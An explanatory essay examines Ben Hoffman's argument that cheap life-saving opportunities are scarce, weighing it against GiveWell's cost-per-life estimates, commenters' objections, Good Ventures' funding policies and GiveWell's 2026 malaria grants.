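# Ben Hoffman's "Drowning children are rare" and the puzzle of the unfilled charity funding gap

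## What Hoffman argued, and how the argument changed

In May 2019 Ben Hoffman, who had once worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an essay called *Drowning children are rare* on his blog, Compass Rose. It disputed a common belief among donors to global health charities that a few thousand dollars will save a life in a poor country, that there is much more of this work to do than money to pay for it, and that people in rich countries should therefore give away a large part of their income. Hoffman (2019) argued that too few people die of the relevant causes for this to be plausible. He also argued that if there were many chances to save lives at that price, foundations with billions of dollars could have funded them, and they had not.

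The title alludes to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Hoffman's *A drowning child is hard to find* (the essay's present title) quotes it from Singer's 1997 essay *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*. Singer asks his students to imagine walking to the university past a shallow pond in which a child seems to be drowning. Wading in would get their clothes wet and muddy and make them miss class. The students all say they would have to do it, even if other passers-by could help and don't. Singer then puts the child in another country, and nearly everyone agrees that distance makes no moral difference. He says we are therefore all in the same situation as the person passing the pond, because the price of a CD, a shirt or a night out can keep someone alive, and agencies such as Oxfam can get the money there. Hoffman notes that Singer still stands by the argument, but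 no longer consistently stands by prices that low.

By 2019 donors were relying on GiveWell for the price of saving a life. Its staff study charities, recommend a handful, and estimate each one's cost per life saved, meaning the donations needed to prevent one death that would otherwise have happened. The estimate for the top charities was a few thousand dollars, with a standing warning not to take it literally. One of these charities was the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bednets.

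Others repeated the number with less caution. The Centre for Effective Altruism promotes effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do the most good with their money and time. In the discussion of *Drowning children are rare* on the forum LessWrong, Hoffman, who writes there as Benquo, quoted the Centre's promise to anyone on a typical American income who gives 10% of it to the Against Malaria Foundation every year: "you will probably save dozens of lives over your lifetime". The arithmetic works if saving a life does cost $5,000, since two dozen lives would then cost $120,000, or $3,000 a year for forty years.

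The large funders are Good Ventures and the Gates Foundation. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and is advised by Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were closely linked at the time, and Hoffman had worked at the two for a year, as he mentions in *All of BenHoffman's Comments + Replies*, the EA Forum's collection of his comments. The Gates Foundation is separate and far larger, with an endowment of $50.7 billion in 2017. Warren Buffett had promised it most of his fortune in 2006, a gift worth more than $30 billion at the time, according to Quartz.

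### The argument in five steps

Hoffman did not number his premises, but they come apart fairly cleanly.

1. **The advertised price.** GiveWell, and the people who repeat its figures, tell donors that a life costs a few thousand dollars. Hoffman uses $5,000, well above GiveWell's estimates at the time, which makes the total bill larger and his own case harder.
2. **The upper bound on deaths.** About 10 million people a year die of what the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study classes as communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. Those are roughly the deaths that the cheap programmes target, and nobody can prevent more of them than occur.
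3. **The wealth of the funders.** The Gates Foundation could pay to prevent all of those deaths, at least for a while, and Good Ventures could pay for a good part of the malaria deaths.
4. **The dilemma.** The foundations have not done so. Either they are "hoarding money at the price of millions of preventable deaths", or they know better and the cheap opportunities are much scarcer than donors hear.
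5. **The advice to small donors.** Neither possibility is a reason for a small donor to step in. Someone who trusts the big foundations can simply give to them, and someone who distrusts them has little reason to believe a price that comes from the same circle.

Hoffman criticized GiveWell most harshly, because it published estimates of what it costs to save a life but advised Good Ventures not to fully fund GiveWell's top charities.

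Preventing ten million deaths a year at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion a year. For malaria alone, Hoffman uses a figure of 619,800 deaths a year, so preventing half of them would cost about $1.55 billion. He also considers a more modest assumption, that only 10% of deaths can be prevented at this price. The table compares the yearly cost of each target with the Gates Foundation's $50.7 billion and with $8.3 billion, a commenter's figure for the money behind Open Philanthropy. It ignores investment returns.

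| Target | Deaths prevented a year | Yearly cost at $5,000 each | Years $50.7 billion would last | Years $8.3 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths in the category | 10 million | $50 billion | 1 | 0.2 |
| A tenth of them | 1 million | $5 billion | 10 | 1.7 |
| All malaria deaths | 619,800 | $3.1 billion | 16 | 2.7 |
| Half of malaria deaths | 309,900 | $1.55 billion | 33 | 5.4 |
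| A tenth of malaria deaths | 61,980 | $310 million | 164 | 27 |

A lower cost per death averted reduces the figure in every row proportionally. One LessWrong commenter quoted a GiveWell fundraising email that put the cost of averting a child's death at $2,400, through a charity that gives children preventive malaria drugs during the high season for malaria. At that cost, the top row falls to $24 billion.

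Hoffman and Alexander Gordon-Brown, who commented at length on the blog, disagreed about whether the $50 billion figure was too high or too low. Hoffman wrote that the true figure was "almost certainly much smaller", since many of these diseases have no cheap mass treatment. Gordon-Brown argued that if the remaining diseases are harder to treat, preventing those deaths costs more than $5,000 each and the total goes up. He meant the cost of preventing all 10 million deaths, whereas Hoffman meant the money that donors could still spend at close to the advertised price, which excludes deaths that cost more to prevent. Hoffman was right by his own definition of the funding gap, though a reader would have had trouble finding that definition in the 2019 text.

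### The versions

The essay went through several states, and the changes matter because one of them took out a support that the original conclusion rested on.

Hoffman originally wrote that the 10 million deaths were falling by 30% a year. On 28 May 2019, Gordon-Brown asked where he had found that figure. According to the study, deaths had fallen by 22.2%, and the death rate by 31.8%, over the ten years from 2007 to 2017. Hoffman agreed, took the post down, and corrected it within the hour. A footnote still thanks Gordon-Brown for catching the error.

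This error affected the main argument. If deaths really fell by 30% a year without further help, the annual cost would shrink from $50 billion to $35 billion to $24.5 billion and so on, for a total of about $167 billion, which one can sensibly compare with a large fortune. A LessWrong reader of the early text quoted a total of $125 billion, probably a sum of this kind, and asked how it could be within reach of a foundation with $50.7 billion. Hoffman pointed to the additional money Gates and Buffett had pledged, and another commenter put their joint wealth at around $160 billion. With the real decline of about 2.5% a year, the total is roughly $2 trillion, more than any foundation has.

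Hoffman kept his conclusion but changed the argument for it. In the corrected 2019 text, he conceded that $50 billion was a yearly figure but argued that the Gates Foundation could immediately wipe out deaths from communicable disease "a couple times over", and that the progress would be permanent or nearly so.

Hoffman also toned down some of the language. Early commenters quote him as calling the low prices "wildly exaggerated", which he later changed to "greatly exaggerated". They also quote him as reporting that GiveWell thought full funding by Good Ventures would be "an unfair way to save lives", whereas in the later wording GiveWell feared that Good Ventures would save more than its "fair share". Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, quoted from the original closing passage in his 29 May reply, *There's Lots More To Do* (jefftk, 2019). In that passage, Hoffman claimed that the argument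 "pretty much destroys the generic utilitarian imperative to live like a monk" and that anyone who said otherwise was talking "obvious nonsense" or repeating marketing copy.

Hoffman's post was received better on LessWrong than on the EA Forum. An early commenter on the EA Forum copy reported that it had a score of 0 from 17 votes there, compared with 36 from 24 votes on LessWrong.

Hoffman made the major revision on 31 January 2020, removing the claim of permanent progress and the line about living like a monk. In 2019 he had put the price of halving malaria deaths at $3 billion a year, which is the price of preventing all of them; the current text puts it at $1.55 billion. He added the 10% scenarios, a long passage arguing that large donors ought to run an experiment at scale if they believe the published prices, and a five-point summary. In the summary he first circulated, he wrote that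 existing donors could cover the yearly gap "completely"; the version now on his blog limits this to "a few years". He kept the dilemma and the comparison of the published prices to advertising, and softened his advice to spend money close to home.

### A yearly bill against an endowment

Gordon-Brown had immediately seen that without the 30% decline, Hoffman was comparing a flow, money needed every year, with a stock, money that a foundation can spend once. He asked why the comparison should use a year. The period chosen determines whether the funders look rich or poor. Over a decade, about 100 million people die of these causes, and at $5,000 each the total is $500 billion, far more than the foundations in question could spend. Over a month, the total is about $4 billion, which looks small. A fair comparison would set the yearly cost against yearly giving, which he estimated at a few billion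 dollars for the Gates Foundation and about a tenth of that for Good Ventures.

It could spend all its money in two or three years. Gordon-Brown objected that it would then have nothing left for good opportunities that turned up later, for example in 2025. Even the $200 billion that Bill Gates committed to spending in an interview with Fortune (2025) would cover a $50 billion annual bill for only four years.

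Hoffman replied that either the cheap opportunities are so plentiful that the Gates Foundation could nearly eradicate communicable disease in one push, or they are few enough that existing money will cover them for a long time. This reply is stronger than it may look, because if one year of very high spending did end the problem, $50 billion would be a one-off price and could properly be compared with an endowment. But the argument then depends heavily on whether the diseases would stay away.

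### Whether one big year would last

Several commenters on Hoffman's blog thought the diseases would plainly return once the spending stopped. One argued this programme by programme. Preventive malaria drugs protect children only for the season in which they take them. Antiretroviral drugs keep people with HIV alive only while someone keeps paying for them. Chlamydia and diarrhoeal disease gradually return to a level determined by infection and cure rates. Bednets last three to five years, and the population grows in the meantime. This commenter guessed that disease would return to about 80% of its expected level within a few years, which at Hoffman's price would still cost about $40 billion a year. Another pointed to measles, where reported cases rose by 30% worldwide in 2017 because of gaps in vaccination. This commenter felt "egregiously misled" on discovering that the $50 billion was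 an annual figure.

Hoffman did not accept the measles example because a rise from the very low level reached after decades of vaccination is far from a return to the level before vaccines. He is right about that. He also argued that the charities with the lowest advertised prices mostly prevent infection rather than treat the sick, so covering everyone at once should slow transmission for years. This argument is somewhat persuasive for bednets. One reader countered that mosquitoes can live on animal blood, but mosquitoes do not pick up the main human malaria parasites from cattle, so the reply does not address the mechanism Hoffman had in mind.

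The lasting benefit depends on "covering everyone", or nearly everyone. Hoffman added "if that were achievable", and said in the same comment that nobody can in practice scale these programmes up radically at the advertised price, so he did not believe that $5,000 a life would buy such coverage. When a commenter pressed him on whether the essay assumed permanence, he answered on 9 June 2019 that saving lives now beats saving them later in several ways, and that "zero is a special number". Eradicating a disease does end the need to spend on it, but smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it was unusually easy to eradicate.

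No large funder has ever spent everything in one year and then stopped, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. Projections for smaller cuts count against Hoffman's argument. Fortune (2025) reported Gates's warning of a "significant reversal in child deaths", with a forecast of 12 million additional child deaths by 2045 if global health funding falls by 20%, and 16 million if it falls by 30%. The foundation behind the forecast campaigns for this funding, so it is not neutral. Still, it would be odd if partial cuts did this much damage and a complete stop did little.

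The stock and flow objection therefore succeeds against the $50 billion version of the argument. A foundation could believe the advertised price and still be unable to fill the gap for more than a year or so, so its failure to do so is not evidence that it is hoarding or that the price is false. The objection fails against the smaller gaps in the table. An endowment of $50.7 billion that earns 5% yields about $2.5 billion a year, enough to cover the $1.55 billion for half of all malaria deaths without spending the capital. The Gates Foundation would have to give up other work to do this, but it could afford it. The gap GiveWell had in mind was one of these smaller ones. A former GiveWell employee who replied to Hoffman on the EA Forum, and who disagreed with much of the essay, wrote that GiveWell's own published analyses put the gaps far below $50 billion a year.

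Hoffman himself seems to have moved to an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's endowment. In a note of 7 July 2022, he endorsed a comment as a good summary of a core point of the essay. The commenter asks how many lives donors can save for between $5,000 and $10,000 each. If the answer is few, a $5,000 donation starts to look less like the cause of an extra life saved and more like "an impact certificate you're buying from Good Ventures" at a price GiveWell sets. If the answer is many, saving the next life costs about as much as the average, and a large donor could check the price by paying to save many lives at once.

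## How many lives can be saved at the advertised price

The number of lives that can be saved at the advertised price depends on how quickly the price rises as donors spend more. The marginal cost is the cost of saving the next life, given everything donors have already funded. The average cost is total spending divided by the number of lives it saves. The two differ when some lives cost more to save than others, because donors usually pay for the cheap programmes first.

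Donors may be able to save far fewer lives at the advertised price than they could by paying more per life. In a hypothetical case, they might be able to save 20,000 more lives a year at $5,000 each, another 80,000 at $10,000 each, and another 400,000 at $50,000 each.

| Lives saved a year | Cost of each | Cost of this step | Total so far | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20,000 | $5,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $5,000 |
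| Next 80,000 | $10,000 | $800 million | $900 million | $9,000 |
| Next 400,000 | $50,000 | $20 billion | $20.9 billion | $41,800 |

A charity in this world can truthfully tell donors that $5,000 will save a life, but only until they have given the first $100 million. That money saves the first 20,000 people, and saving all 500,000 costs 209 times as much.

Hoffman's method of multiplying every death by $5,000 would give $2.5 billion here. That is 25 times the funding gap at the advertised price, which is $100 million, but less than an eighth of the cost of saving everyone. On these numbers, Hoffman was right to call the true figure smaller if it means the gap at the advertised price, and Gordon-Brown was right to call it larger if it means the cost of saving everyone.

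The steps matter to a small donor too. If a large foundation will pay for the rest of the first 20,000 lives anyway, an outsider's $5,000 only frees $5,000 of the foundation's money. That money saves half a life at the next step, so the outsider's real price is $10,000 per life. A commenter under jefftk's reply on the EA Forum guessed that the real price, counting only lives that would not otherwise have been saved, was $20,000 to $30,000. The commenter attached "very high uncertainty bounds" and showed no calculation, but the guess is reasonable if large funders do behave like this. They also thought Hoffman had made too much of the point, but were unhappy with some of the marketing.

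In February 2026 a reader named Myron Hedderson raised the matter again under Hoffman's post. Hedderson thought it very ungenerous to apply today's marginal cost to every death, since the price would surely rise as the cheap options ran out. Hoffman replied with his narrower definition of the funding gap and said he believed GiveWell meant the public to understand the term that way. Hedderson agreed that this gap was not large, but had never taken GiveWell to say it was. Reading GiveWell as a layperson, Hedderson had understood that a typical charity could use between a few hundred thousand dollars and tens of millions more in the coming year. On this view, GiveWell can truthfully tell the public that about $5,000 saves a life, but not that $5 billion saves a million.

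In the same thread, Hoffman cited GiveWell's 2015 estimate that its top charities had a total funding gap of $88.8 million, which is about the amount in the first row of the table. So he was right, at least for 2015, that the gap at the advertised price was small.

### The proposed experiment

Hoffman also argued that a large gap would be easy to demonstrate. If hundreds of thousands of lives could be saved at $5,000 each, a foundation could end malaria deaths in one country for a year and measure the drop in deaths. GiveWell did not use malaria death counts to judge the Against Malaria Foundation because it considered them too noisy, but Hoffman thought such a large and sudden drop would still be obvious. He expected the experiment to show a true price "much lower or much higher" than the published one, since GiveWell had already adjusted its figure for the chance that a programme doesn't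 work. A good result would also attract other donors, who could fill the next year's gap. He thought the case for an experiment was even stronger for deworming, where GiveWell attributed most of the expected benefit to a 1–2% chance that the treatment is fantastically good.

In the LessWrong discussion of the revised essay, two commenters estimated the cost of preventing all malaria deaths in Madagascar, an island with about 6,000 a year. At $5,000 per death prevented, the total would be $30 million a year. The first commenter guessed that the average cost was closer to $50,000, which would bring the total to $300 million, and asked who would get the money. As far as the commenter knew, Open Philanthropy employed no epidemiologists or aid workers. The commenter thought it would have to persuade a charity to move its whole operation to Madagascar, win over the government, and hire enough good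 scientists to collect data on an entire country. By then the experiment might cost $1 billion a year, and if it went badly, nobody could tell whether the methods or the rushed move was to blame.

The second commenter estimated the cost of bednets for Madagascar's entire population of 26 million. Nets cut the risk of catching malaria by about 70%, so they might prevent 60% of a year's deaths. The commenter guessed that nets do half as much good per dollar in Madagascar as in the best locations, which gave a total of around $50 million. Multiplying the population by $4.50 a net gave about $100 million. Each death prevented in the first year would therefore cost between $14,000 and $28,000, although nets last longer than a year and also prevent a lot of non-fatal illness. The commenter would not have been surprised if preventing the remaining deaths cost ten or even a hundred times as much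 per life, and thought it possible that nobody knows how to do it at any price.

The worst problem for the cheaper version is the uncertainty in the death counts. Between 2010 and 2017, yearly estimates for Madagascar ranged from about 2,200 to about 7,300, with error bars running from just above zero to nearly twice the estimate. A 60% cut would reduce 6,000 deaths to 2,400, but the estimate had already been lower than that in one year without any experiment.

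Hoffman agreed with the first commenter that nobody could scale these programmes up at the stated marginal cost. This was one of his main points, and it frustrated him to see it used as a counterargument, since his summary gives two explanations for why such experiments haven't been done, and one is that they are impossible. He found the second estimate less convincing because, he wrote, a place where $5,000 saves nobody does not make $5,000 more plausible as a global figure.

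That is fair, but a large gap still does not imply that a decisive experiment is possible. Ending malaria deaths in a country means paying for the hardest cases as well as the easiest. The 20,000 lives in the example that could be saved cheaply might be scattered across a dozen countries and make up a small share of the deaths in each, in which case $5,000 a life would not end malaria in any country. The first commenter recalled that a real attempt, on Zanzibar, had cut transmission by 94% but had needed much more than bednets, because most of the difficulty lay in what remained after the easy measures.

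An experiment also needs only to compare people who got the programme with similar people who did not, which is much cheaper than ending malaria in any one place.

### Nets for the whole of Congo

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to buy 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and cover part of the cost of distributing them. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death averted. The plan is to reach almost every household in the country at least once between 2027 and 2029.

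Nets this cheap still needed a funder in 2026 because the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes, limits any one country to 10% of its malaria money. Congo has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths and few other donors. GiveWell expected that about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would go without a net campaign if the grant weren't made. It counts only half of the nets as additional, because the Global Fund would otherwise have bought some itself and will now spend that money on delivery.

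Congo's share of malaria deaths is about 67,000 a year, so over three years the grant would prevent around a third of them (somewhat less, since GiveWell also counts deaths to which malaria contributes indirectly). Recorded deaths are unlikely to fall by a third, though, because Congo has had net campaigns for years and much of the benefit comes from stopping deaths from rising as the old nets wear out.

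GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a better test than watching the national total. Congo's provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so children on one side of a provincial border may have new nets while those on the other side have old ones or none. GiveWell staff used a large household survey from 2023–24, in which women recalled the births and deaths of their children, and matched each household to the latest campaign in its province. They then compared nearby households on opposite sides of a border. Recent campaigns had significantly reduced malaria infections and children's overall risk of dying. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing the results when it published.

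This is GiveWell's evaluation of its own work, at least until the replication is published. It is still the kind of outcome data that Hoffman faulted GiveWell for not monitoring, and it cost far less than eliminating malaria from a country.

Besides evidence that nets save children in Congo, the price per life depends on other inputs, above all the number of children malaria would kill without nets, which GiveWell estimates using models with little direct data behind them. GiveWell thinks its figure for malaria's share of child deaths could be off by 30% in either direction. It is also unsure whether other funders will cut back in response to such a large grant. GiveWell scores programmes as multiples of a fixed benchmark of good done per dollar. Its best guess for this grant is 16 times the benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates run from 5.4 to 20.8 times. The advertised price therefore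 holds up, but within a wide range, roughly $3,200 to $12,200 per life if the cost varies inversely with the multiple.

### The price as the money grew

If the cheap opportunities were as scarce as Hoffman thought, GiveWell's estimated cost of averting a death should have risen steeply as its donors gave more. GiveWell did expect some increase. In a briefing for donors, GiveWell (2021) put the cost at about $5,000, up from the $3,500 that Hoffman was quoting in 2015. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, predicted that the cost would rise to $6,000 and then $8,000. He considered this good news because it would mean that donors had used up the cheapest opportunities.

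It has not happened yet. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs per life saved for 2022 to 2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate children, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell (2025) estimated that its 2024 grants would save 74,000 lives, and its *Metrics Report 2025* gives a figure of 86,000 for the following year. Dividing all the money GiveWell directed in a year by the lives it expected to save gives an upper limit on the average cost per life saved, because some of the money went to grants with other aims.

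| Year | GiveWell's cost per life saved | Money directed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $5,000 | over $400 million (expected) |
| 2024 | at most $5,400 | $397 million |
| 2025 | at most $5,000 | $427 million |
| 2026 | about $4,100 (Congo grant only) | over $1 billion (expected) |

These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the later prices look even lower. But they are all GiveWell's own estimates, and a flat price is weaker evidence for a flat cost curve than it looks, for two reasons. GiveWell has many more researchers than it used to, and they have found new programmes to fund, with 71% of the 2025 money going to programmes outside the top charities. Governments have also stopped funding some programmes.

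Total foreign aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2026) cited a projection that health aid will be more than 25% below its 2024 level by 2030. GiveWell responded with 25 grants totaling $53 million, over half of it for malaria prevention. Cuts like these increase the number of lives that donors can save cheaply. If a government in the invented example had been saving another 30,000 lives at $5,000 each and then stopped, the gap at that price would grow from $100 million to $250 million without any disease getting worse. Some of the cheap giving opportunities in 2026 therefore exist because other donors cut back, and they are weak evidence about whether Hoffman was right in 2019.

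The gap is now far larger than the $88.8 million of 2015. GiveWell's *$3.5 Billion in New Commitments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures* estimates that GiveWell could spend at least $9 billion on malaria and more than $20 billion on other health and development programmes over six years, or almost $5 billion a year in total. According to the title of the Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap*, the nets charity could use $4 to $5 billion of new funding over the same period. An EA Forum commenter argued in 2019 that the charity could not have used $2.3 billion a year to end malaria deaths, and the charity's own figure is still only about a third of that per year.

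Some of these lives would cost more than $5,000 to save. GiveWell's bar for funding at the time of the Congo grant was 6 times its benchmark. By the same conversion, a programme that only just clears that bar saves a life for about $11,000, though this is a rough figure because the score includes benefits other than lives saved. At prices between $4,100 and $11,000 per life, $9 billion would prevent between 800,000 and 2.2 million malaria deaths over six years, or 22% to 60% of all those expected at the current rate. The top of that range is hard to believe, so much of the gap would probably cost nearer $11,000 per life to fill. This would mean that, at least for now, quite a lot of lives can be saved at the $5,000 to $10,000 each that Hoffman asked about.

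Nine billion dollars over six years is $1.5 billion a year, about what Hoffman calculated it would take to halve malaria deaths at $5,000 per death prevented. He thought spending on this scale should produce a visible drop in the death figures. So far, no such drop has followed GiveWell's spending. The World Health Organization estimated 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, with a range of 561,000 to 738,000, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. Hoffman's figure for 2017, from a different source, was 619,800. GiveWell (2026) plans a report on why malaria has not declined despite more than $1 billion of its funding.

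The sums involved explain much of this. GiveWell estimates that its malaria grants over nineteen years will save more than 235,000 lives. Even if all of those lives were saved in one decade, they would equal about 4% of malaria deaths, well within the margin of error. A reply to the EA Forum post *Why is it so hard to know if you're helping* adds that total malaria funding has stalled since 2010 while the population at risk has grown, so just keeping deaths level may be an achievement.

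Much larger sums are coming. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations between 2026 and 2028, including $2 billion for expanded malaria work in 2027 and 2028. That $2 billion would prevent about 180,000 deaths at $11,000 a life, or nearly 490,000 at $4,100. If the benefits arrive over four years, there would be 45,000 to 120,000 fewer deaths a year. A drop of 45,000 could easily fall within the World Health Organization's margin of error, but a drop of 120,000 would be difficult to miss unless the aid cuts push deaths up by as much at the same time.

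## Why a rich foundation might leave the gap open

Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's top charities all the money they could use in 2015. The funding gaps listed in GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) add up to $227.5 million. Hoffman estimated that the foundation had about $10 billion to draw on, and GiveWell was advising it to give away up to 5% of its capital a year, which would be $500 million. Yet GiveWell recommended that it give the top charities only $44.4 million. Hoffman argues that a foundation that does this is either hoarding money or doesn't believe the published cost of saving a life. GiveWell published a different explanation, which was about other donors.

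### Funging, matching and splitting

Individuals were giving the top charities tens of millions of dollars a year, and GiveWell thought this could grow a lot. If Good Ventures filled every gap, GiveWell would have to stop recommending these charities to individuals. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies for a large donor. Funging means giving less because others gave more. Good Ventures would wait until February, see what individuals had given in December, and pay whatever was still missing. Matching means giving a dollar for every dollar that individuals give. Splitting means deciding on a fair share of the gap in advance and giving that amount regardless of what others give.

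Suppose a stranger gives $5,000 to a charity whose gap is much larger than that.

| Policy | How Good Ventures responds | What the charity gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full funging | Gives $5,000 less | $0 |
| One-for-one matching | Gives $5,000 more | $10,000 |
| Splitting | Gives the same | $5,000 |

Under full funging, the stranger has in effect given $5,000 to Good Ventures. GiveWell expected people who understood this to stop giving, and it did not want to rely on people who misunderstood it. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, also worried that the many donors who were uncomfortable with Good Ventures' more debatable grants would be paying for those grants without knowing it. Matching gives individuals the strongest reason to donate, but it would have let them decide how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities.

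GiveWell chose splitting, except for the most valuable gaps, which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. These included money to help a charity grow or enter a new country, and at least $1 million for each top charity as a reward for meeting GiveWell's standards. GiveWell cared more about getting these funded than about other donors' incentives. For other opportunities that looked much better than giving cash to very poor people, it suggested that Good Ventures fund 50%. It chose this figure largely to avoid suspicion that it had calculated the share from what individuals were likely to give.

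The most valuable gaps, which GiveWell called must-fund, came to $24.9 million. The total reaches $88.8 million if we continue down GiveWell's list and include half of a $24 million sum that the Against Malaria Foundation would probably not need that year. Half of that total is $44.4 million, so the figures are right, but they don't fit the policy GiveWell described in words. Paying all of the first $24.9 million and half of the remaining $63.9 million would have cost $56.9 million. GiveWell actually used the larger of two amounts, either all of the must-fund gaps or half of the whole $88.8 million, which included them. Good Ventures therefore paid for only $19.5 million of the other opportunities, or 31%. The $88.8 million, which Hoffman has cited as the charities' total gap, leaves out everything lower on the list, more than half of which was for GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash.

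GiveWell knew that this would leave nets unfunded. After Good Ventures' grant, the Against Malaria Foundation would still need $27.5 million to avoid a probable slowdown, and GiveWell expected all other donors together to give about $15 million by the end of January. Even if every dollar went to nets, the Against Malaria Foundation would be $12.5 million short. At GiveWell's 2015 estimate of about $3,500 per life saved, that shortfall would lead to about 3,600 deaths. Donors may have supplied some of the money later in the year, so the actual number of deaths was probably lower.

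### What happens the following year

Splitting also protects the impact of small donors less well than it seems to. Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out in 2016 that a gap left open one year is often still there the next. If a small donor's $5,000 reduces next year's gap by $5,000, Good Ventures' half share falls by $2,500, and the charity has only $2,500 more than it would have had without the donation. The year after, the foundation gives $1,250 less, then $625 less. After *n* years the charity's net gain is $5,000 divided by 2ⁿ, which tends to zero.

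Some needs lapse if they aren't funded in time, and a gift that meets one of them does make a lasting difference. If a share *x* of the unfilled gap lapses each year and the foundation then pays half of what remains, a gift eventually adds 2*x*/(1 + *x*) of its face value. The table applies Shulman's results for lapse rates of 10%, 25% and 50% to a $5,000 gift and an advertised price of $5,000 per life.

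| Share of the gap lapsing each year | What $5,000 eventually adds | Donor's real cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $909 | $27,500 |
| 25% | $2,000 | $12,500 |
| 50% | $3,333 | $7,500 |
| 100% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

At a 10% lapse rate, the real price falls within the $20,000 to $30,000 range that an EA Forum commenter guessed. This estimate assumes the money Good Ventures saves does no good, which is too pessimistic if the foundation spends it well. Shulman also agreed with a reader that early money can help a young charity grow and so make next year's gap bigger.

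Good Ventures used splitting for the top charities for only one season, so the series did not continue. But GiveWell had told donors in 2015 that its approach would avoid "any reality or appearance" of funging. Shulman was right that GiveWell could not promise this without accounting for later years.

### The last dollar

A year later the explanation was different. A foundation that plans to spend all its money will eventually make its least valuable grant, and a dollar it saves today adds to the money available then. So it should make a grant now only if the grant does more good per dollar than that last dollar will. In 2015 GiveWell had assumed that the last dollar would do about as much good as a dollar of cash transfers, and it estimated that a dollar spent on nets did about ten times as much. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the last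 dollar would probably do more good than a dollar given to the top charities.

He imagined four ways this could turn out to be true. The foundation might come to put much more weight on future generations, or on animals. A cause such as pandemics or the risks of advanced AI might become able to absorb billions, or something nobody had thought of might turn up. If each has an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A saved dollar is then worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times a dollar given to the top charities today, even if it is worthless otherwise.

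The conclusion depends heavily on those numbers. With a 5% chance for each possibility, the combined chance is 19% and the saved dollar is worth about 0.9, so saving roughly breaks even. Karnofsky offered the figures only as an illustration and called his view "very tentative" and "unstable".

Taken alone, it would have meant giving the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky instead recommended $50 million. He did not want the foundation to swing between almost nothing and more than $100 million whenever he changed his mind, because charities and other donors could not plan around that. He would also have been uncomfortable giving nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save for speculative ones. The $50 million was a fixed sum rather than a share of the gap, and the 5% limit did not determine it, because Good Ventures' total giving was still well below that limit.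 With a fixed sum, a stranger's $5,000 again adds the full $5,000, unless the foundation responds by moving its own money to another charity.

### Whether the two years' reasons conflict

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman complained that when he discussed the policy with people in effective altruism, they kept switching between explanations that could not all be true. If the top charities do more good than Good Ventures' last dollar would, Good Ventures should fund them fully. If they do less good, it is unclear why Good Ventures funds them at all.

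Karnofsky replied on the EA Forum that he and his colleagues had changed their minds. In 2016 they thought the last dollar they would give away would do more good than a dollar given to the top charities. In 2015 they had thought it would be worse, "but not much worse", so they fully funded what looked far better than the last dollar and shared the cost of the rest. They had also had little time to think in 2015, and a promise to fill every gap would have been hard to take back.

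It is consistent to believe different things in different years, but "not much worse" is an odd description of 2015, when GiveWell's published benchmark for the last dollar was a tenth as good as its estimate for nets. Karnofsky later called that benchmark something of a lower bound, which explains part of the difference. It is more awkward that the recommendation only rose from $44.4 million to $50 million when the argument behind it had reversed. Karnofsky openly said he had been reluctant to go far below the previous year's amount. Hoffman was therefore right that neither theory explains the sums very well. Caution explains them better, and a funder can be cautious without hoarding money or hiding that its stated price is false.

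### Whether "fair share" was the reason

In the 2019 essay, Hoffman reduced GiveWell's reasoning to a worry that Good Ventures would save more than its "fair share" of lives. A LessWrong commenter thought this was a serious distortion. The commenter wrote that GiveWell had used the phrase to explain what splitting is, and had chosen splitting because of other donors' incentives. The commenter also wrote that GiveWell had been discussing shares of funding, and had never said it would be bad for anyone to save too many lives. Hoffman asked what the difference was, when the only question was how much to give to a set of charities. He was told it was like the difference between thinking that Gareth gives too much to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinking that Gareth isn't letting enough babies die.

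The commenter is right that GiveWell wanted to raise more money for these charities in the long run, and GiveWell exempted the most valuable gaps from the split. But GiveWell was also concerned about shares, as Hoffman said. It objected that a donor who filled every gap would be paying "a much greater share of the funding than ought to be necessary". Hoffman's sentence is unfair mainly because it leaves out the goal of raising more money.

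Hoffman also disputed the size of the share. In *GiveWell*, a series of posts on the 2015 decision, he argued that $10 billion spread over twenty years comes to $500 million a year, while other donors had given about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015. If each side gave in proportion to its means, Good Ventures' share would be about 93%. He thought the fair figure was probably lower, but still well above 80%. Karnofsky answered that what mattered was how much individuals might give over the long term, and that 50% was a plausible guess.

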